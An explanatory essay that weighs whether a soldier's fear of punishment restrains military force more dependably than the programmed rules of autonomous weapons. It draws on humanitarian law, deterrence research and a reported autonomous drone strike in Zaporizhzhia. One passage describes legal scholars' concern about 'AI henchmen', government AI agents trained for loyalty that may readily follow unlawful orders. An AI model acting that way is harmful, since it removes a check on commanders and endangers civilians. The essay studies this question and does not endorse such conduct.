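# Human accountability as a safeguard on military force: does a person who can be punished show more restraint than a machine following rules?

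## The question and the law behind it

Armed forces restrain the people who fight for them partly by threatening to punish them. If a soldier kills unlawfully, investigators can question him, prosecutors can charge him and a court can send him to prison. Accountability is this exposure to investigation and punishment for what a person did, ordered or failed to prevent, and a machine has none. Lawyers, officers and engineers disagree about what changes as armies hand the choice of targets to software. Some think that removing the person who can be punished removes a restraint. Others think that fear of prison never restrained soldiers very well, and that rules inside a machine could spare more civilians.

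Suppose a car speeds toward a checkpoint outside a town at dusk and does not slow at the sign. The driver may have a bomb in the boot, or he may have bad brakes and a sick child on the back seat. The soldier at the barrier has a few seconds to decide whether to fire. Her training, her orders, her conscience, and the knowledge that an inquiry may follow if she kills a family all hold her back from firing too soon, but the fear that the car will kill her pushes her to fire.

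A machine in her place would consist of a gun on a mount, a camera, and software that sorts what the camera records into categories. It would not fear death or a court. It would hold its fire only if its programmed rules, the limits its makers or users set on its conduct, covered a car like this one. These rules might require a minimum confidence before firing, or forbid any shot at a vehicle that has not yet passed a certain line. If they did not fit a driver with bad brakes, nothing else in the machine would keep it from firing.

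### What the law requires at the checkpoint

The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, covers both guns. Its duties bind people and states, so in the machine's case they fall on whoever planned, authorised and launched the attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions is the fullest written statement of the relevant rules. The United States never ratified it but accepts the core of these rules as binding custom.

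Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, never at civilians taking no direct part in the fighting. The Protocol requires them to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. Proportionality forbids an attack, even on a lawful target, if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions in attack requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, give a warning where circumstances allow, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian.

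These rules don't set a number for how much doubt about the car is too much or how many bystander casualties are excessive. They leave both to a reasonable commander's judgement, which is difficult for a programmer to turn into a fixed threshold.

Rules of engagement turn some of that judgement into orders. They are a military's own instructions on when and how its troops may use force, and they are often stricter than the law. At a checkpoint they typically prescribe a sequence of steps: signs and lights, a shouted warning, a warning shot, a shot at the engine, and fire at the driver only if the car keeps coming. This sequence is already close to a computer program, but the hard part for both soldiers and software is working out whether the driver has understood the warning.

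A soldier who breaks these rules may face a court-martial, a military court that tries members of the armed forces. American prosecutors normally charge unlawful killings by their own troops as murder or manslaughter under the military code, not as war crimes. Other national courts can try war crimes as such, and the 1949 Geneva Conventions oblige every state party to search for people suspected of the gravest ones and to try them or hand them over, whatever their nationality. The victors of the Second World War set up an international tribunal at Nuremberg, the UN Security Council created others for the former Yugoslavia and Rwanda in the 1990s, and the International Criminal Court in The Hague began work in 2002. It can take a case only where states are unwilling or unable to investigate and prosecute genuinely, and its statute gives it jurisdiction over natural persons, meaning human beings.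 Commanders can also be held responsible for crimes that they failed to prevent or punish, but a weapon cannot be prosecuted.

Soldiers must normally follow orders, but they have a duty to refuse a manifestly unlawful one, meaning an order so plainly criminal that obeying it is no defence. If the car stops, the family climbs out with their hands up, and an officer shouts to shoot them, a soldier who fires is guilty along with the officer. American courts-martial ask whether the accused knew the order was unlawful, or whether a person of ordinary sense would have known. This duty makes soldiers a check on their commanders, and a weapon can be such a check only if someone has designed it to refuse unlawful orders.

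People on both sides of the dispute sometimes overlook that a crime requires a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call mens rea. A soldier who kills a family because she honestly and reasonably mistook their car for a bomb has not committed murder. The threat of prison can therefore deter malice and recklessness but does much less to prevent honest mistakes. If software recognised cars and people better than a frightened twenty-year-old soldier does, programmed rules could in principle reduce those mistakes too.

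### What counts as an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition is close to the one in the US Department of Defense's standing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which covers any system that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the 2012 version had the word "human" before "operator" and the new one does not. The directive defines an operator as a person, so the change makes little difference to the definition.

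The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same test. It points out that the user therefore does not choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*. Sari (2026), in a legal working paper, finds the same core in most definitions.

People who agree on the wording still disagree about which cases it covers. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, starts from the complaint that no one can agree on what the term means. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right, and calls for a new definition to match. The American wording may well change, because a presidential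 memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year.

A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition because its pilot watches the video, picks the target and fires, and a court-martial can question him about the decision. Software that only recommends targets also falls outside it, because a person still has to approve the strike. The best-known examples are Lavender and The Gospel, which +972 Magazine and the Guardian described as Israeli systems that generate and rank targets for human approval. Hindustan Times reports that the Israeli military rejects that description and calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence.

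The harder case is what soldiers in Ukraine call last-mile autonomy. An operator designates a target, and software steers the drone through the final seconds, after jamming has cut the radio link. The Department of Defense would class this as semi-autonomous, since a person selected the target. Its directive also lets the operator select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a given model. A semi-autonomous drone can look identical to an autonomous one, with the same airframe, camera and computer.

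### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. In the New York Times report *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, Kramer (2026) described what Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and a forensic team had concluded. Operators had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Once it was close, its software picked the exact target, most likely propane tanks, which it had been trained to recognise. According to Hindustan Times, the station was 14 kilometres from the front, and the drone arrived with about five others, none of which had a radio link to an operator either.

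The Russian attack on the city that day is not in doubt. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) carried an agency photograph of rescuers in the rubble. Sources outside Ukraine have confirmed little else. The chipmaker Nvidia confirmed that photographs from the Times showed its Jetson Orin, a minicomputer that costs a few hundred dollars, but the modules in those photographs came from two other drones, which had not exploded.

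The most important claim, that this drone selected its own target, depends on what Ukrainian officials say they read on an unencrypted module. They say it held terrain images for navigation and code that showed which kinds of object the drone would attack. The absence of antennas, which first made the air defenders suspicious, is weaker evidence. A drone without antennas could just be flying a preset route, as the Polish daily Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* pointed out.

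Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, told Kramer that the strike "would be" the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) repeats the claim without the conditional. Bondar's claim covers only Russian drones. The Ukrainian account is detailed and plausible, but it comes from a party to the war, and the decisive evidence is code that Ukrainian specialists examined themselves.

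Even if every detail holds up, people chose the petrol station, so the decision to kill was not entirely the machine's. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, called the drone "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects". Whether it was semi-autonomous in the American sense depends on whether the tanks at a single named station count as a specific target group. That reading is strained, because according to the Ukrainian account the operators gave the software a category to look for and never pointed to particular tanks.

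Under the law, the case looks worse for the people than for the software. A petrol station is normally a civilian object, and attackers may strike it only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite advantage. A court would want to hear from whoever chose it as a target. The software could reportedly recognise propane tanks, and no published account mentions a rule in it about people standing nearby. The duty to call off an attack meant little here because no operator could reach the weapon after launch, so fear of punishment could have restrained the operators and their superiors only before then.

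### Punishment as a restraint

Courts punish for several reasons, with different effects. Retribution gives the offender what he deserves for what he did. It may matter enormously to the relatives of the dead, but on its own it restrains nobody. Removal, which criminologists call incapacitation, takes the offender away from the place where he could offend again, as when a soldier is imprisoned or discharged from the army. Deterrence is restraint that comes from expecting to be punished, and it reaches everyone who hears of the case as well as the person in prison. How well it works depends on the certainty of punishment (how likely it is) and its severity (how heavy it is).

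Removing a soldier from service has a counterpart for machines, and it is arguably more effective. The Department of Defense requires that its people be able to deactivate AI systems that behave in unintended ways. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must also verify that engineers can reprogram it quickly. Discharging a soldier deals with only that soldier, whereas an army can correct a software fault in every gun that runs the same code, provided someone notices the fault and wants to fix it.

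But removal comes only after the first wrongful killing, while deterrence can prevent it, which is why most of the dispute concerns deterrence. Software that picks out propane tanks cannot anticipate or fear punishment, so deterrence can only work on the people involved with the weapon.

### Strength, reliability and the two claims

Comparing a soldier who fears punishment with a programmed gun requires two measures that people often confuse. The strength of a constraint is how much forbidden conduct it rules out when it works. Its reliability is how likely it is to keep working when orders change, something unforeseen happens or someone tampers with it.

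A rule that blocks every shot at an unidentified car is very strong, but it is useless if a technician switches it off. The Department of Defense lists ways a weapon can fail, including coding errors, enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. It also accepts limits on how strong a rule should be, since reducing failures, as it defines the term, does not mean minimizing risk "by never engaging targets".

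A constraint that is less effective while it works can still prevent more wrongful shootings if it works more often. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gun's rules stop 99 of every 100 wrongful shootings while they work, but work on only 60 days out of 100. If the occasions for wrongful shooting are spread evenly over the 100 days, the rules prevent about 59 per cent of them (0.99 × 0.60). If fear of a court-martial stops only 70 of every 100 but works on 90 days, it prevents 63 per cent (0.70 × 0.90).

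That sum depends heavily on the occasions being spread evenly, though. If half of them fall on the ten days when fear fails, say because those are the days after an ambush, fear prevents only 0.70 × 0.50, or 35 per cent. The gun's figure would drop in the same way if an enemy disabled its rules just when a crowd was passing. Averages also don't show whether failures happen separately or together. Soldiers can lose their restraint one at a time or as a whole unit, while a bad update can affect every copy of a program at once.

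One side of the dispute holds that self-interest and fear of punishment restrain people less strictly than code could restrain a machine, but more dependably. A soldier still wants to stay out of prison when her orders change or something happens that no rule covers. A programmed rule works only until someone edits it or conditions no longer resemble those in which it was tested.

The other side holds that soldiers lose their restraint when it is most needed, because of anger, loyalty to comrades, cover-ups and impunity (the regular failure to punish crimes). A machine has no urge to avenge a dead friend, and if it follows its rules at all, it will also follow them the day after an ambush.

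Both sides could be right about the failures they describe. Fear of prison may stop restraining a soldier after an ambush, and the gun's rules may stop working after a bad update. If so, the two sides disagree about how often each failure happens and how many people die when it does.

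## The case for fear of punishment as a weak but dependable restraint

A soldier at a checkpoint wants to stay out of prison, keep her rank and pension, and go home to people who think well of her. She wants these things whether or not her commander cares about them. The case for fear of punishment builds on this, and it runs as follows:

1. People value their liberty, their careers and their reputations.
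2. Criminal punishment threatens all of these, whoever gave the order to commit the crime.
3. A commander can change a soldier's orders, but he cannot delete her concern for her own future.
4. A large crime needs many people, and any one of them may refuse to take part or may report it.
5. A machine has no such concern, so it holds back only where its programmed rules make it.

If all this is true, a commander planning a large crime runs a risk with human troops that he would not run with machines, unless someone had built the machines to refuse.

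In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) make nearly the same argument about AI agents that work for a government. They cite the law professor Jack Goldsmith, who called the threat of criminal sanction for subordinates "a very powerful check on executive branch officials". No court can meaningfully punish what they call "AI henchmen", agents whose makers trained them for loyalty alone. The full article, *Law-Following AI*, adds that such agents may follow unlawful orders much more readily than human employees would. But O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan propose training agents to refuse those orders, so they treat fear of punishment as something engineers might be able to replace.

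### What a soldier has to lose

People value their liberty, but they may still break the law because they value other things too. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, the classic economic treatment of crime, first published in 1968, assumed that a person commits an offence when he expects more from it than from any other use of his time and resources. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else and differ only in what they stand to gain and lose. The criminologists Mears and Stafford (2025), in *Getting Deterrence Right*, point out that people also weigh what they would gain and lose by obeying the law, and complain that many studies of deterrence miss such considerations.

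Trying to obey the law can put a soldier at risk. If she refuses an order because she thinks it is unlawful and a court later disagrees, she can go to prison. If she reports a comrade, she may have to go on patrol with his friends the next morning.

Concern for reputation is an especially unreliable reason to obey the law. In *Deterrence*, a review of the research on crime and punishment, Nagin argues that censure from friends and family and the loss of social standing may harm an offender far more than the sentence does, and that an arrest alone may be enough to cause them. This discourages robbery in a town where most people disapprove of it. But in a platoon whose members think a killing was justified, a soldier may lose standing for reporting it but not for taking part.

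The second premise, that she can be punished no matter who gives the order, is legally correct when the order is manifestly unlawful. In practice, though, she risks punishment only if someone finds out, investigates and prosecutes, and her commander may be able to influence all three steps.

### Probability times severity

Becker's model shows how much that influence is worth. Write *p* for the chance of conviction, *f* for the punishment expressed as a sum of money, *Y* for what the offender gains from the crime, and *U* for how much he values an outcome. The value that he expects from the crime is

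EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

If he is indifferent to risk, only the average outcome matters to him, and the right-hand side reduces to Y − p × f, where p × f is the expected sanction, or the probability of punishment times its severity. If he would neither gain nor lose from the alternative to the crime, he commits the crime when his gain from it is larger than the expected sanction.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a soldier is thinking of shooting a prisoner. She puts the chance that anyone finds out at 50 per cent, the chance that a court then convicts her at 40 per cent, and the sentence at five years. Her expected sanction is 0.5 × 0.4 × 5, or one year in prison. Now suppose that her commander keeps journalists out of the area, collects the platoon's phones and writes the patrol report himself, which cuts the chance of detection to 5 per cent. Her expected sanction falls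 to 0.05 × 0.4 × 5, or 0.1 year (about five weeks), although the law is the same and she values her liberty as much as before. Lawmakers would have to raise the sentence to 50 years to bring the expected sanction back to one year by severity alone.

So the third premise is true, but it isn't enough to establish what supporters claim. Although the commander cannot remove the soldier's concern for her future, he can make it nearly irrelevant to what she does next.

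Supporters can reply that he controls only part of the probability of punishment. A hospital, a satellite company or a surviving prisoner may hold evidence he never sees. An American president can pardon a soldier convicted by court-martial, but the pardon doesn't bind a foreign court, and the treaty that created the International Criminal Court sets no time limit on prosecution. For a twenty-year-old soldier, that leaves decades in which governments may change and comrades may start to talk.

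A commander who offers soldiers protection from punishment must also change what they believe. *Perceptual Deterrence* (Tyler, 2024), a social psychologist's review of the research, concludes that people respond mostly to the risk they perceive, which is often far from the real one. The commander therefore has to persuade each soldier he needs that the protection will last, whereas a technician can edit a machine's rules without having to persuade the machine. This difference is a better reason to call fear dependable than the claim that nobody can tamper with it.

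### Why certainty matters more than severity

If deterrence depended only on the chance of punishment multiplied by its severity, a 20 per cent chance of five years in prison would deter as well as a 10 per cent chance of ten years, since the expected sentence in both cases is one year. Becker saw that, because police and courts cost money, the cheapest policy would then be to catch very few offenders and punish them extremely harshly.

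He also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment affects crime more than its severity does. In his model, this is true only of people who like taking risks. They would fear a 20 per cent chance of five years in prison more than a 10 per cent chance of ten, while a cautious person would fear the ten years more.

Later research has mostly supported the judges. Nagin picks out five studies of the threat of prison that he finds convincing, and long sentences do badly in them:

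- Under California's "three strikes" law, people with two serious convictions faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rate was about 20 per cent lower than that of a comparable group who had been tried for a second such offence but convicted of a lesser one.
- In Florida, offending hardly fell when young people turned 18 and came under the much harsher adult courts.
- In Richmond, Virginia, far longer federal sentences for gun crimes had no apparent deterrent effect.
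- In an experiment with people who had not paid their court fines, the threat of a short but nearly certain spell in jail got many of them to pay.

Nagin concludes that the first increments of punishment deter and that further years on an already long sentence add little, possibly nothing.

The evidence on policing is much stronger. In September 1944 German soldiers occupying Denmark arrested the country's entire police force. Robbery and other street crimes, which depend on whether police are visibly present, rose sharply, while fraud changed less. In Washington, D.C., crime around the Mall fell when terrorism alerts brought more officers there in 2002 and 2003. In *Criminal Deterrence*, a review of the economic literature, Chalfin and McCrary (2017) found considerable evidence that crime responds to police, and far less that it responds to the severity of sanctions.

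Nagin has narrowed the principle to the chance of getting caught. Punishment requires the authorities to catch, prosecute, convict and sentence the offender, and its overall probability is the product of the chances at each step. Nearly all the evidence concerns the first step, and nobody has shown that an equal improvement at a later one, such as a higher conviction rate, would deter as much. In the example of the prisoner, the commander has therefore weakened the part of the threat that the evidence supports best.

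The drop may also be steeper than the formula implies. Tyler cites an estimate by the criminologist Raymond Paternoster that a risk below about 30 per cent has little or no effect on behaviour. If that threshold applies to detection, the soldier with a 50 per cent chance of being caught is above it, but the soldier with a 5 per cent chance is so far below it that her expected five weeks would have little or no effect. If it applies to conviction, even the first soldier falls below it, because her overall chance of being convicted is only 20 per cent. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of Nagin's work for American policymakers, even draconian punishment is ineffective when criminals think they are unlikely to be caught.

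The perceived risk of punishment also changes with experience. Stafford has long argued that people learn from escaping punishment as well as from suffering it, and from what happens to others as well as to themselves. A platoon that sees one killing go unpunished learns that the next may go unpunished too. Tyler describes a similar change among drivers after a publicised crackdown on drunk driving. Offences fell at first, then returned to their old level as the public realised that the actual chance of being caught was still low.

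There are reasons for some caution about all these findings. Mears and Stafford object that most researchers study the certainty of punishment on its own, although every punishment also has some severity and some speed, and the three interact. They think it remains unclear, after more than 250 years of theory, under what conditions legal punishment deters. Tyler accepts that deterrence often works but calls its effects weak, and cites a study of drug laws in which differences in perceived risk explained about 5 per cent of the variation in drug use. The people in these studies were burglars, drivers and drug users, and only research on armies can settle whether soldiers respond in the same way.

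### A hundred soldiers and a hundred copies

So far the argument has concerned one soldier, and on that evidence her fear of punishment looks like a modest restraint. Its supporters rely on numbers to make up for this. If each of *N* people independently has a chance *p* of refusing or reporting, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With 100 soldiers and a chance of 2 per cent each, this comes to 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 per cent. A commander can therefore be almost sure of any one soldier but not of the whole company. With ten soldiers the figure is only 18 per cent, so the protection is much stronger against massacres and deportations than against a killing by one squad.

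If 100 identical copies of one program replaced the soldiers, and all faced the same situation, they would all act alike. If the program had a 2 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that at least one copy refused would also be 2 per cent.

People's advantage is less decisive than it looks, because the average number of refusals is two in both cases. The soldiers' refusals are spread thinly over many occasions, while the copies all refuse together or not at all. A program with a 95 per cent chance of refusing the order would do better than the company on any measure, because none of the 100 guns would fire when it refused. Differences between people are valuable when each person is likely to comply, but the calculation doesn't show that people are more likely than a well-designed program to refuse.

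The premise also conflates refusing with reporting. If two of 100 soldiers refuse to fire, the other 98 still can, and the refusal stops the crime only if the commander can't replace them, as when one of them is the only pilot. A report can expose all 100, but it normally comes after the victims are dead. Reporting prevents the crime only if the commander or his troops foresee a report and fear it.

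The 2 per cent is an invented figure, and the result depends heavily on it. If the chance were 0.1 per cent per soldier, the chance that at least one of 100 refused or reported would be about 10 per cent. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used the same formula to estimate how long large groups can keep a secret, and took his leak rates from three scandals that did come out. The rate was about four leaks per million people per year for both the US National Security Agency's mass surveillance of internet users and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from black men with syphilis. For the FBI's unsound forensic tests, it was about 245 per million. At the highest rate, the chance of a leak among 100 people in a year would be only about 2.4 per cent.

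Grimes deliberately made these rates low. For instance, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as knowing the secret, though far fewer can have known about the programme. A soldier who has watched a massacre, by contrast, knows what she saw. But Grimes could only study secrets that had come out, so his sample leaves out the best-kept ones. Nobody knows the right figure for soldiers, and 2 per cent could easily be too high or too low.

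The FBI case also shows that reporting a problem can make no difference if the people who receive the reports do not act on them. Frederic Whitehurst, who worked there, wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors between 1992 and 1997 about the flaws in the tests, and they ignored him. The scandal broke in 1998.

### When loyalty turns a company into one person

The 87 per cent figure assumes that soldiers decide independently, so that knowing what one decides does not help predict what the others will decide. Grimes makes the same assumption about leaks. Independence is a poor description of a company of soldiers who have trained and lived together and depended on one another to stay alive.

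Suppose that the 100 soldiers belong to ten squads, and that the members of each squad are so close that they always decide together. There are then only ten independent decisions. If each squad has a 2 per cent chance of breaking ranks, the chance that at least one does is 18 per cent. If the whole company decides together, the chance is 2 per cent, the same as for the identical machines.

Loyalty can weaken this restraint even when it is not total. If each soldier in half of all companies has a 4 per cent chance of refusing or reporting, and nobody in the other half ever would, the average is still 2 per cent. But the chance of at least one refusal or report is about 98 per cent in the first kind of company and zero in the second. The average of those is 49 per cent, compared with 87 per cent when every soldier has a 2 per cent chance. A commander who can tell the two kinds apart will give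 the order to a company where nobody would refuse or report.

Fear of punishment can even make soldiers less likely to report an unlawful shooting. A soldier who is afraid of prison has a reason not to take part, but once she has fired, the same fear gives her a reason to keep quiet, because a report would expose her too. A commander who makes sure that everybody takes part therefore gives all of them a reason not to report it.

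Supporters can fairly answer that a large crime seldom stays inside one loyal group. Drivers, medics, clerks, neighbouring units and the people who watch the drone video may all learn of it, and they owe less loyalty to the men who did the shooting. The chance of a report depends on how many people know and decide independently whether to speak. If ten such outsiders each had a 2 per cent chance of reporting the crime, the chance of at least one report would be 18 per cent, even if every soldier in the company kept silent. That is far below 87 per cent, but a commander who wants to reduce it has to keep the crime small or very secret.

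### What fear of punishment lets through

Supporters of the argument concede that the restraint is weak. Fear of punishment does almost nothing to restrain a soldier who is confident that nobody will find out. If she kills someone at night, with no survivors and only friends as witnesses, the risk of punishment may be too small to deter her. The fear can also encourage further killing, since a soldier who has shot one prisoner has a reason to shoot another who saw it. A machine programmed not to fire on people who have surrendered would follow that rule whether or not anyone would find out, provided it could recognise surrender.

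Tyler notes that deterrence works on economically motivated offences such as burglary, but not on crimes that people commit in the heat of the moment. The threat of punishment is therefore more likely to restrain a soldier who plans to sell army fuel than one who shoots a prisoner minutes after a friend's death.

Fear of punishment can also do little to prevent honest mistakes, such as when a soldier fires on a car that is carrying a sick child. Fear may make her look twice, but once she has looked as carefully as she can in a few seconds at dusk, a heavier penalty can't help her see better. Punishing every wrong guess might make her hold fire longer, but that would let more bombs through.

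Supporters claim that fear of punishment is reliable because it can restrain a soldier even in situations nobody foresaw. If a car fails to stop at a checkpoint because its brakes are bad, she can still worry about having to answer for shooting at it. That worry makes her cautious but doesn't tell her what is in the car, and the caution lasts only as long as she believes someone might investigate.

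### Fear, conscience, training and honour

People who make this argument often confuse fear of punishment with the other things that hold a soldier back. In the example of the family who have climbed out of their car with their hands up, suppose the officer who shouts to shoot them also convinces the soldier that no court will ever hear of it. If only fear of punishment restrained her, she will fire. If she still refuses, the reason may be conscience, because she thinks killing them is wrong. It may also be training, because instructors have drilled her to lower her rifle when hands go up, or honour, because she would be ashamed to be that kind of soldier even if nobody ever knew.

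The numbered argument is only about the first of these motives. A soldier's refusal to join a massacre is evidence that people can check their commanders, but it isn't evidence that deterrence works unless there is reason to think she feared a court. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan themselves don't want officials to rely on that fear. They find it troubling to treat the law as a set of incentives, and argue that government employees should refuse illegal orders rather than obey them and accept the penalty.

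Tyler's review suggests that these other motives may matter more. Studies that compare them find that belief in an authority's legitimacy, meaning its right to make rules, influences whether people obey the law more than the risk of punishment does. This belief also works when nobody is watching, whereas an authority that relies on deterrence has to keep watching indefinitely. If this holds for soldiers, conscience would be the more reliable restraint in those who have one, and fear would matter most for those who don't. But a soldier who believes in her commander's right to give orders may obey an unlawful one for that very reason.

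Training is the motive for restraint that most resembles programmed rules, because an institution instils it in advance and can instil something worse. Conscience and honour are harder for a commander to change by order, but he can select the men who have least of them, or spend months telling his troops that the people they will face are vermin.

Fear and conscience may also interfere with each other. Psychologists and economists have argued that penalties can crowd out the wish to do right, because people start to think that accepting the penalty entitles them to do the act. Tyler describes more recent and more encouraging research, which suggests that authorities may be able to keep their legitimacy when they use force through fair procedures. In a study of policing in high-crime areas, officers trained to treat the public fairly reduced crime while the police gained legitimacy. The study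 did not include soldiers, but it gives armies a reason to care whether their troops regard courts-martial as fair, whatever the conviction rate.

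## Evidence on whether discipline and prosecution restrain armed forces

The effect of punishment is harder to study in armed forces than among burglars and drivers. Researchers can't choose at random which platoons to prosecute, fighters have good reasons to lie about what they did, and few people keep reliable records of crimes during a war. Most researchers have therefore either asked former fighters how their units behaved or compared the number of civilians killed before and after a court gained the power to prosecute.

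Both methods can show that punishment and restraint go together, but it is much harder to show that fear of punishment caused the restraint. A commander who punishes looting may also plan better and keep his men fed, so they have less reason to loot. Armies that punish may attract better recruits. Soldiers may also show restraint out of conscience.

### Discipline in Sierra Leone

The civil war in Sierra Leone lasted more than ten years and, by Human Rights Watch's estimate, killed over 50,000 civilians. In 2003, a little over a year after it ended, Humphreys and Weinstein surveyed 1,043 former fighters from all five factions (*Handling and Manhandling Civilians in Civil War*, 2006). They chose places at random, and people too where they could, and asked each person about one randomly chosen period of the war. They counted fighters as one unit if they had served in the same faction and area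 at the same time.

The researchers measured discipline by asking how likely a fighter was to be punished for offenses such as getting drunk in combat, or robbing, raping or killing someone in his own unit. This is close to what criminologists call the perceived certainty of punishment, and it doesn't include severity.

They scored abuse of civilians from 0 to 1, using eight questions. Some asked whether the unit took food by force, and others whether a fighter would get away with robbing, raping or mutilating a civilian. Discipline predicted this score better than anything else they measured. Their figures imply that a unit one standard deviation above average for discipline scored about 0.15 lower on abuse, a large difference when the average unit scored only 0.22. The pattern also held within each faction, so it doesn't just reflect the contrast between the notoriously cruel main rebel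 army and the milder Civil Defence Forces.

Units that had recruited with promises of money or diamonds were more abusive, and so were ethnically mixed units. Units fighting near home, or among civilians of their own ethnic group, treated people better on average, but the difference disappeared once Humphreys and Weinstein allowed for the units' other characteristics. The same was true of units whose members had joined alongside friends and family, so informal ties of that kind apparently did not affect how a unit treated civilians.

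The main difficulty is that the discipline and abuse scores both partly measure punishment. A unit counted as disciplined if it punished crimes against comrades and as less abusive if it punished crimes against civilians, so a commander who punished everything would produce the correlation even if nobody behaved any better. Humphreys and Weinstein checked for this by removing all questions about punishment from the abuse score. Discipline still predicted abuse, and they describe their core findings as essentially unchanged, but its coefficient fell from 0.75 to 0.29. Some of that drop may come from the change of scale, but the relationship between discipline and how units behaved could still be much weaker than the main result suggests.

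The researchers also never asked directly who had killed whom. A war crimes tribunal and a truth commission were just starting work, and many former fighters worried that they would be next. Fewer than 8 per cent said their unit had targeted an unarmed village, though villages were a major target in the war. For roughly four in ten units, the researchers relied on only one or two people, though they gave those units less weight.

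They also could not establish what caused what. Humphreys and Weinstein suggest that groups with diamonds to hand out attract opportunists, who are hard to discipline and quick to rob. They also suggest that a leader who recruits by force may deliberately mix strangers together so that they can't organise against him. In the first case, the kind of people who joined would explain both the indiscipline and the abuse, and in the second, the leader's aims would.

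### Discipline serves whoever is in command

Humphreys and Weinstein assume that abuse benefits the individual fighter but harms his group, because civilians who have lost everything flee and stop supplying food. If so, a sensible commander wants to stop it. They accept that when the leaders themselves want civilians dead, as in a genocide, discipline makes the killing more efficient instead of preventing it.

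The evidence from Sierra Leone doesn't support the most important claim made for fear of punishment, that it makes soldiers a check on their commanders. The fighters there feared their own superiors, and a superior who can punish looting can also punish a refusal to shoot. In this respect discipline inside a unit resembles programmed rules, since both impose the restraint that the people in charge want. A soldier who fears an outside court is in a different position, because her commander doesn't control the court.

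Discipline can also wear down over time. In *Violence Against Civilians in the Second Intifada*, Manekin (2013) studied Israeli combat soldiers who had served during the Palestinian uprising of the early 2000s. Violence that superiors neither planned nor authorised, which Manekin calls opportunistic, was strongly associated with longer deployment among civilians. Manekin attributes this to the erosion of social and moral restraints.

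A soldier presumably faced the same legal threat of court-martial in his first month as in his last, so a change in the law can't explain the pattern. But he may have learned that nobody investigates. A longer deployment also gives him more occasions to hit someone and more time to grow tired and angry. The association alone can't show whether his conscience or his fear of punishment weakened.

### Whether the International Criminal Court restrains governments

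The International Criminal Court mostly pursues leaders, so a soldier at a checkpoint is very unlikely to be tried there. Its prosecutor had indicted only a few dozen people by the time Jo and Simmons (2016) published the best-known study of its effects, *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?* The study covered 101 states that had experienced a civil war since 1945 and followed them from 1989 to 2011. For each state and year, it used a count, drawn from media reports, of the civilians whom government forces had intentionally killed.

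Their statistical model compares states and years while allowing for other influences, such as whether a civil war was under way, how democratic the state was and how many civilians the rebels were killing. For every 100 civilians that it would otherwise predict a government to kill, it predicts:

- 53 if the state has ratified the court's treaty;
- 57 if the prosecutor opens one more examination or investigation, or issues one more arrest warrant, per year over three years, anywhere in the world;
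- 61 if the state moves one step up a four-level scale of national laws against international crimes.

These figures may not show that the court deterred killing, because governments choose whether to ratify, and those that do may already have decided to stop. *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later*, published by OpenGlobalRights and openDemocracy, raised this objection to an earlier draft. It noted that Simmons had argued in previous work that some violent states joined after a political transition in order to constrain themselves. The article said that the court may have helped to prevent backsliding in such cases, but that it is a stretch to say it deterred anyone.

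Jo and Simmons tried to address the problem by comparing ratifiers with similar states that had not ratified, and by controlling for each government's record of amnesties, peacekeeping, trials and truth commissions. The estimated effects of ratification and of the prosecutor's actions barely changed, while the effect of national laws narrowly lost statistical significance. But as they acknowledge, matching similar states can't fully account for unmeasured differences. A new government's private decision to stop killing is one such difference.

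The figure for the prosecutor's actions could reflect other worldwide changes in the same years, because the number of investigations and warrants in a given year is the same for every country. Jo and Simmons allowed for the court's creation in 2002, which partly addresses this problem.

### Prison or disgrace

Even if the court restrains governments, fear of prison may not be the reason. With a few dozen indictments across the world, a general's chance of conviction was tiny, far below the roughly 30 per cent at which Paternoster thought a risk begins to affect behaviour. Jo and Simmons distinguish prosecutorial deterrence, the fear of trial and punishment, from social deterrence, the fear of losing aid, allies or support at home. A court can produce social deterrence with very few trials, because it shows others which conduct to condemn.

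Some of Jo and Simmons's results suggest that formal law and informal pressure work together. More foreign aid was associated with less killing in states that had ratified the Rome Statute, but aid made little difference elsewhere. Growth in the number of human rights organisations showed the same pattern. Jo and Simmons say that they aren't trying to separate the effects of law and pressure.

The size of the effect is hard to believe, though. They estimate that each additional human rights organisation in a ratifying state saves between three and six civilians. The average government in their sample killed 34 civilians a year (leaving out Rwanda in 1994), so by that estimate about ten more organisations would end the killing. More probably, the number of organisations grows in countries where politics is already becoming less violent.

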